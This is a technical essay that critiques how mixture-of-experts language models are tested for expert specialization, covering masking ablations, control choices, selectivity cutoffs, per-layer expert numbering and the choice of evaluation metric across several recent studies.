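The zeros in the random columns may simply mean that the router never selected the masked experts, rather than that time and geography experts matter and ordinary experts don't. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) describes the same architecture, which uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts per token in each layer and rescales their weights to sum to one. A random expert is therefore active on only about 1.2 percent of tokens. If its selections at different tokens were independent, the router would have an 89 percent chance of never selecting it in a ten-token prompt. In a renormalizing router, masking an expert that the router never selects has no effect by construction.

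The suppression study explains its null results on cardinal numbers and discourse words in this way. It does not report how often the random experts were active, and the same explanation may well account for all four of their zero results. In that case, the test shows that blocking an active time expert changes the output more than blocking an expert that was probably idle, but not that the time expert matters more for time words than the other experts active on the same tokens.

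Those other experts would make a better control. At each token where the router selects the time expert, it also selects up to 11 others in that layer. Blocking each of them in turn would show whether a 34 percent drop is exceptional. The geography result is another reason to make this comparison. Blocking the geography expert changed the overall output far more than blocking the time expert did, as measured by KL divergence, but it reduced the probability of its own category less.

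In a more informative test, the same study blocked the time expert together with 99 of its neighbours in the router's space. This lowered the probability of time words by 33.4 percent, almost the same as blocking the time expert alone. Its neighbours are likely replacements for it, so if one of them had been making up for part of the loss, blocking it too should have increased the drop. The result suggests that the time expert accounts for nearly all of what the group contributes to time words on these prompts. A random set of 100 experts would also be a more useful control than a single random expert, because it would contain about 1.2 active experts per token on average.

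### Testing the method on a model with known structure

If an ablation finds no specialized experts, either the model has none or the method failed to find them. A model with a known organization can help distinguish these explanations. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a possible test case alongside an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data. During EMO's training, the router chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token had to use experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects came to share experts.

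The researchers ranked experts for each subject by their average routing probability on a small set of examples, and even a single example was enough. Keeping only the top 25 percent of experts lowered EMO's score on exam questions in that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 points for the ordinary model. Keeping only 12.5 percent lowered the scores by about 3 and 15 points, respectively. A simple routing statistic can therefore identify a useful group of experts when training has produced one.

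EMO is a less suitable test case for the side effects of masking. Its training rule divides the routing probabilities inside the pool by their sum, which is also the effect of setting every other expert's logit to minus infinity. The pool ranged from 8 experts to all 127, not counting one shared expert, so EMO was sometimes trained with most of its experts masked. The ordinary model was not, so some of its larger loss may come from unfamiliar gate weights and replacement experts rather than from a lack of specialized groups. Training the ordinary model with a random pool for each document would also train it to work with masked experts, without encouraging related documents to share experts.

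## From damage to a claim about function

If masking one expert harms arithmetic far more than masking another that is used equally often, the first expert matters for arithmetic, but it may matter just as much for prose or code. The super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are an extreme case. Removing them halves the model's score on school mathematics, but Su and colleagues found largely the same super experts on prose, code and Chinese exam questions.

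### Three claims of increasing strength

A test of specialization has to measure damage both to the task that the expert supposedly serves (the on-target effect) and to other tasks (the off-target effects). An ablation is selective if its off-target effects are small relative to its on-target effect. The table gives invented increases in loss, in nats, from masking each of three experts.

| Masked expert | Arithmetic (on-target) | Prose | Code | Worst off-target ÷ on-target |
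| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Masking A harms arithmetic the most, but it harms everything else nearly as much. Masking B does half as much damage to arithmetic and very little elsewhere. C has a perfect selectivity ratio, but its effect of 0.02 nats could be noise, so a selectivity test also needs a minimum on-target effect, such as the damage from masking control experts.

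The weakest claim is that an expert matters for arithmetic, and it holds for A and B if their on-target effects exceed the control's. A stronger claim is that the expert matters more for arithmetic than for other tasks. That holds only for B, and only for the tasks in the table, since nobody measured how masking B affects other tasks, such as chemistry.

Nothing in the table supports the strongest claim, that B computes arithmetic. Masking B would still harm arithmetic selectively if B only recognized numerals and later layers did the adding. Showing that B performs a particular computation requires predicting which problems will fail when it is masked. For example, if B supplies the carried digit in addition, masking it should cause errors on 47 + 38, which requires a carry, but not on 42 + 35.

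### Six families in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues ran the most explicit test of selectivity, on Cohere's Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much routing weight each expert received. They then ranked the experts by lift, which compares an expert's share of the routing on one kind of text with its usual share. They grouped the 16 experts with the highest lift into a family for each of Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning.

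They fixed the families and their expected roles before any ablation, so the results could not influence the choice. Then they masked one family at a time in every mixture-of-experts layer.

To count as a module, a family needed an on-target effect above a random baseline and a worst off-target effect of at most one third of its on-target effect. The baseline was the mean plus two standard deviations of the damage from about ten random sets of 16 experts. The lenient version applied these conditions to the measured effects. The strict version used 95 percent intervals, obtained by resampling the test items. The lower end of the on-target interval had to exceed the baseline, and the upper end of the off-target interval had to be below one third of that lower end.

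The table gives the increases in loss, in nats per token, with the languages tested on Wikipedia articles.

| Family | On-target effect (95% interval) | Random baseline | Worst off-target effect | Ratio | Lenient test | Strict test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73 to 1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
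| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.19 | Not given | | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed the strict test. Masking its family raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The off-target column compares each language only with other languages, and each capability only with other capabilities. The result supports the claim that this family matters more for Arabic than for the other languages, but it doesn't show whether masking the family also harms mathematics.

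These runs used a compressed version of the model that stores each expert weight in about 4 bits. Compression might have blurred the differences between experts, so Salomone and colleagues repeated the ablations at full 16-bit precision. Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict test, with an on-target effect of 1.81 nats. Spanish went from passing the lenient test by 0.002 nats to failing it by 0.015.

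### Verdicts that change with the measurement

Masking the Spanish family was selective on passages from FLORES-200, a collection of the same texts in many languages. But on Wikipedia, it also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, almost exactly one third of the on-target effect. Salomone and colleagues attribute this to experts that the two families share, although they also say that they did not isolate the cause.

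A simpler explanation, consistent with the table, is that the Spanish family has no special connection to Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic families share two of their 16 experts, but so do two random sets of 16 drawn from 128, on average. The random baseline for Arabic is 0.64 nats, so an increase of 0.43 is within the range for experts picked at random. The one-third rule compares the off-target effect with the on-target effect, but not with the damage from masking random experts on the off-target task, so it penalizes a family when the off-target task is fragile.

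The mathematics family has a slightly better ratio than the Arabic one but fails the strict test because its effects are small and the measurements are uncertain. The interval around its off-target effect of 0.08 nats extends above 0.11 nats, which is one third of the lower end of its on-target interval. This failure means that the data did not establish selectivity, not that the family is unselective.

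The accuracy results were different. Masking the mathematics family lowered the score by 16 points on MATH-500 and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a ratio of 0.69. Salomone and colleagues suggest that answering questions in either test draws on shared reasoning, while predicting a short correct answer does not. That is plausible, but they used only 25 problems from MATH-500 and 80 from MMLU-Pro, so the drops represent four problems and about nine questions.

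Masking the code family didn't change the score on 60 HumanEval programming tasks, but it raised the loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics problems by 0.62. The increase on coding problems was larger than masking any other capability family caused on that family's own problem text. These results needn't conflict. Loss on problem text measures how well the model predicts the wording of the question, which it doesn't have to generate to solve the task. A sample of 60 tasks could also miss a modest drop in programming ability.

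The number of modules also depends on the cutoff. Under the lenient test, three families qualify with a cutoff of one third, four would qualify with 0.36, and only two with 0.30.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because the router can separate its script and vocabulary from other text, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. But Chinese also has its own script, and its family has the worst ratio in the table.

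### What the controls leave open

Salomone and colleagues chose each family of experts for being used unusually often on its own kind of text, but compared it with sets chosen at random. A random set of 16 experts fills one of a token's eight slots on average. Suppose the Arabic family fills three slots on Arabic text and half a slot on English text, and that removing any expert raises the loss by 0.2 nats per slot. Masking the family would raise the loss by 0.6 nats on Arabic and 0.1 on English, while masking a random set would raise it by about 0.2 on either. The family would have three times the effect of a random set on Arabic, and an English-to-Arabic ratio of one sixth, even though its experts were no more useful to Arabic than the others selected on the same tokens.

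Activity probably doesn't explain everything, because the code family had high lift and still wasn't selective. Masking other experts that are equally active on Arabic text would show how much it explains. The damage also combines the loss of the masked experts' outputs with the effects of the experts that replace them, and the study has no zeroing condition to separate the two.

As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues analysed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which earlier work had found to use different experts for languages and tasks. They compared sets of experts by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 0.60 between the sets for two languages and 0.19 between the sets for a language and a task. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Their routing statistics can therefore detect separate groups. But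 they report no masking results for Qwen3, so the control doesn't show that the ablation and the one-third rule would identify a real module.

The study also acknowledges that it has no negative control. One option would be to split a mixed collection of text at random, pick experts by their lift on one half and test them against the other. The procedure should reject such a family, because there is no function to find. EMO would make a better positive control, because the research institute Ai2 trained it to be modular and showed that small groups of its experts work well on their own.

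### The same numbers at every layer

Another problem is that each family appears to be a single list of 16 expert numbers masked in all 32 layers, even though Salomone and colleagues recorded routing separately for each layer. The same number refers to a different network in each layer, so masking one family would mask 512 networks.

Expert numbers are arbitrary. Renumbering the experts in a layer, along with the matching rows of the router matrix, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. But the same masks would then cover different experts, so the test could give a different result.

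In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how expert numbers differ between layers. They looked in each layer for a "standing committee", a few experts that rank near the top for almost every subject. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee consists of experts 7, 13, 22 and 42 in layer 3, experts 28, 43 and 54 in layer 11, and experts 4, 14, 47 and 61 in layer 19. No number appears in more than one of these layers, and the same is true of the three layers listed for OLMoE and the three for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

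Suppose each of the 32 layers has four experts that favour Arabic, 128 in all, with their numbers scattered at random. Even the best single list of 16 numbers, applied to every layer, would mask only about 45 of these experts, along with about 467 others that have no special role in Arabic. The mask would leave most of the Arabic experts in place and add a good deal of unrelated damage.

Using one list for every layer therefore makes selectivity harder to find. The Arabic result is more notable because it passed anyway, although the effect could come from a few experts in a few layers. The negative results are weaker than they look, because code could have highly selective experts whose index numbers differ from layer to layer. A better test would rank all 4,096 layer-expert pairs and mask the top 512.

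### What experts might specialize in

A test can also fail because it looks for the wrong kind of function. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues relate routing to the geometry of the residual stream and argue that we should not expect a router to group text as people do unless training encourages it. Researchers have proposed several other descriptions of what experts do.

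In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks. They showed a language model the 20 passages on which an expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert's role. For example, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and expert 12 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A second language model then used these descriptions to distinguish passages on which the expert was active from other passages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8 for most experts.

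For causal evidence, Herbst and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts and estimated how much each expert's output raised the score of a word it was supposed to promote. In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer. But OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer for each token, and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the word's score at all is in the top eight. The method also analyses only the intact model's output, so it doesn't test what happens without the expert.

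In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose instead that an expert serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. They argue that features which rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activity into interpretable features, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They then sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning.

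If an expert served one domain, its 20 features should fall into just one of the 50 clusters, whereas random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 clusters for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for one of gpt-oss-20b, both well below the random figure, so an expert's features are somewhat related. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. These results rule out experts with a single narrow topic, but a broad domain such as medicine could cover several clusters.

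Lasy and colleagues dispute the high scores for the fine-grained descriptions. Herbst and colleagues tested on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, where answering "active" every time gives an F1 score of 0.67. With 15 percent active passages, that strategy scores 0.26. Under these conditions and a stricter definition of a match, descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method averaged 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, while RouterInterp's averaged 0.60 and 0.49.

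The two accounts may differ partly because they draw on different samples. An expert's 20 strongest passages could all show its main function, while the features that predict its selection also cover its minor functions.

In a 2025 study of multilingual routing, Bandarkar and colleagues called an expert multilingual if the router selected it much more often in some other language than on general English text, and a task expert if the router selected it much more often on mathematics or medicine. When they required a difference of at least 30 percentage points, no expert in any of four models was both. The groups may be quite small, since their mathematics interventions used between 9 and 22 experts per model, and a cutoff this high ignores experts that are moderately more active on both. In exploratory runs, they could disable many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts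 in the early and late layers, without much harm. Performance dropped sharply when they disabled multilingual experts in the early and late layers or task experts in the middle layers.

The standing committees described by Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest another division, between a few general-purpose experts and many peripheral ones that handle specialized content. Each account has different implications for masking one expert.

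| Account | Expected damage from masking one expert | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-grained tasks | One kind of operation fails, whatever the subject | Damage to several unrelated kinds of token |
| Unrelated features | Several unrelated kinds of token suffer | Damage to only one kind |
| Separate language and task experts | Either other languages or a task suffers | Equal damage to a task in English and to general text in other languages |
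| Standing committee | A core expert's loss harms most subjects, and a peripheral expert's loss harms few | A core expert whose loss harms only one subject |

These predictions assume that the replacement expert doesn't compensate for the masked one. None of these studies tested its account by masking one expert at a time. Doing so on a broad collection of text and sorting the tokens by their increase in loss would help distinguish the first two accounts. The most damaged tokens might all be closing brackets, or a mixture of C directives and names of spices.

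The usual comparison of average scores on a few subjects would miss this difference. If masking an expert raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in 200, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. An expert with several unrelated functions can also look perfectly selective if the off-target tests cover none of its other functions. Lasy and colleagues make this point about existing ablation results, which show that an expert is involved in a language or task but not that this is its only function.

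### Choosing a metric

Even with the right experts and controls, the same ablation can look harmless on one measure and severe on another. Suppose the correct option in a two-choice question leads the wrong one by 3 logits, and masking cuts the lead to 0.5. The model still chooses correctly, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss on the answer rises from 0.05 to 0.47 nats. Or suppose a written solution has 50 steps, and masking lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 95 percent. The loss rises by only 0.04 nats per step, but the chance of a fully correct solution falls from 61 to 8 percent.

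*Don't Skip the Baseline* (2026) reports this kind of contrast in a comparison of methods that run fewer experts per token. As the number of experts fell, scores on two multiple-choice tests declined smoothly towards chance, but scores on GSM8K's written mathematics problems dropped abruptly towards zero. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Multiple-choice accuracy can instead understate damage, because it can't fall much further once a model is guessing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on OLMoE, only perplexity still distinguished between versions this badly damaged.

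It is easy to mistake a formatting error for a lack of knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues masked the standing committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and tested the model on MMLU's four-option questions.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% | 14% |
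| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 5% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee is functionally important. But a model that had lost its knowledge and guessed would get about 25 percent of its answers right, and the masked model scored well below that, so something must be pushing it away from the correct option or corrupting the format of its answers. Changes in gate weights may contribute. The committees listed for this model hold 61 to 71 percent of their layer's routing weight, so masking one would make the remaining experts' weights about 2.5 to 3.4 times as large. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that they did not compare the committees with random or equally busy experts.

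In Command A+, by contrast, masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by only about 11 points. Salomone and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. However, if this mask also used the same expert indices in every layer, it may have missed many of the busiest experts in each layer.

A damaged model can score higher than the original. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes ablations of components associated with medical text in six models. On PubMedQA, where the model answers medical research questions with yes, no or maybe, accuracy fell by 5 to 38 points in five of the models. In Qwen1.5, it rose from 14.6 to 35.4 percent after one ablation and to 46.4 percent after another. After the first ablation, Qwen1.5 answered "no" to 481 questions, and after either ablation it missed all 55 questions whose correct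 answer was "maybe". The model's preferred answer had changed, but there was no sign that its medical knowledge had improved.

The measure should therefore match the claim.

| Claim about the expert | Suitable measure | Additional check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It helps process a kind of text | Loss on fixed text | Which tokens account for the increase |
| It helps recall a fact | Lead of the right answer over wrong ones, in logits | How often the model chooses each option |
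| It helps carry out a task | Correctness of generated answers | How many answers are unreadable or in the wrong format |

Loss on fixed text also depends on the choice of text. Articles from the Arabic and English Wikipedias differ in subject as well as language, so an expert that handles football or geography could appear to favour one language. Translations of the same passages, as in FLORES-200, keep the subject constant, though they may read less naturally than original writing. They also let researchers compare the total loss on each sentence instead of the loss per token, which matters because a sentence may take twice as many tokens in one language as in another. If masking adds 20 nats to the loss on a sentence in both languages, the increase per token is 1 nat for a 20-token version and 0.5 for a 40-token version.
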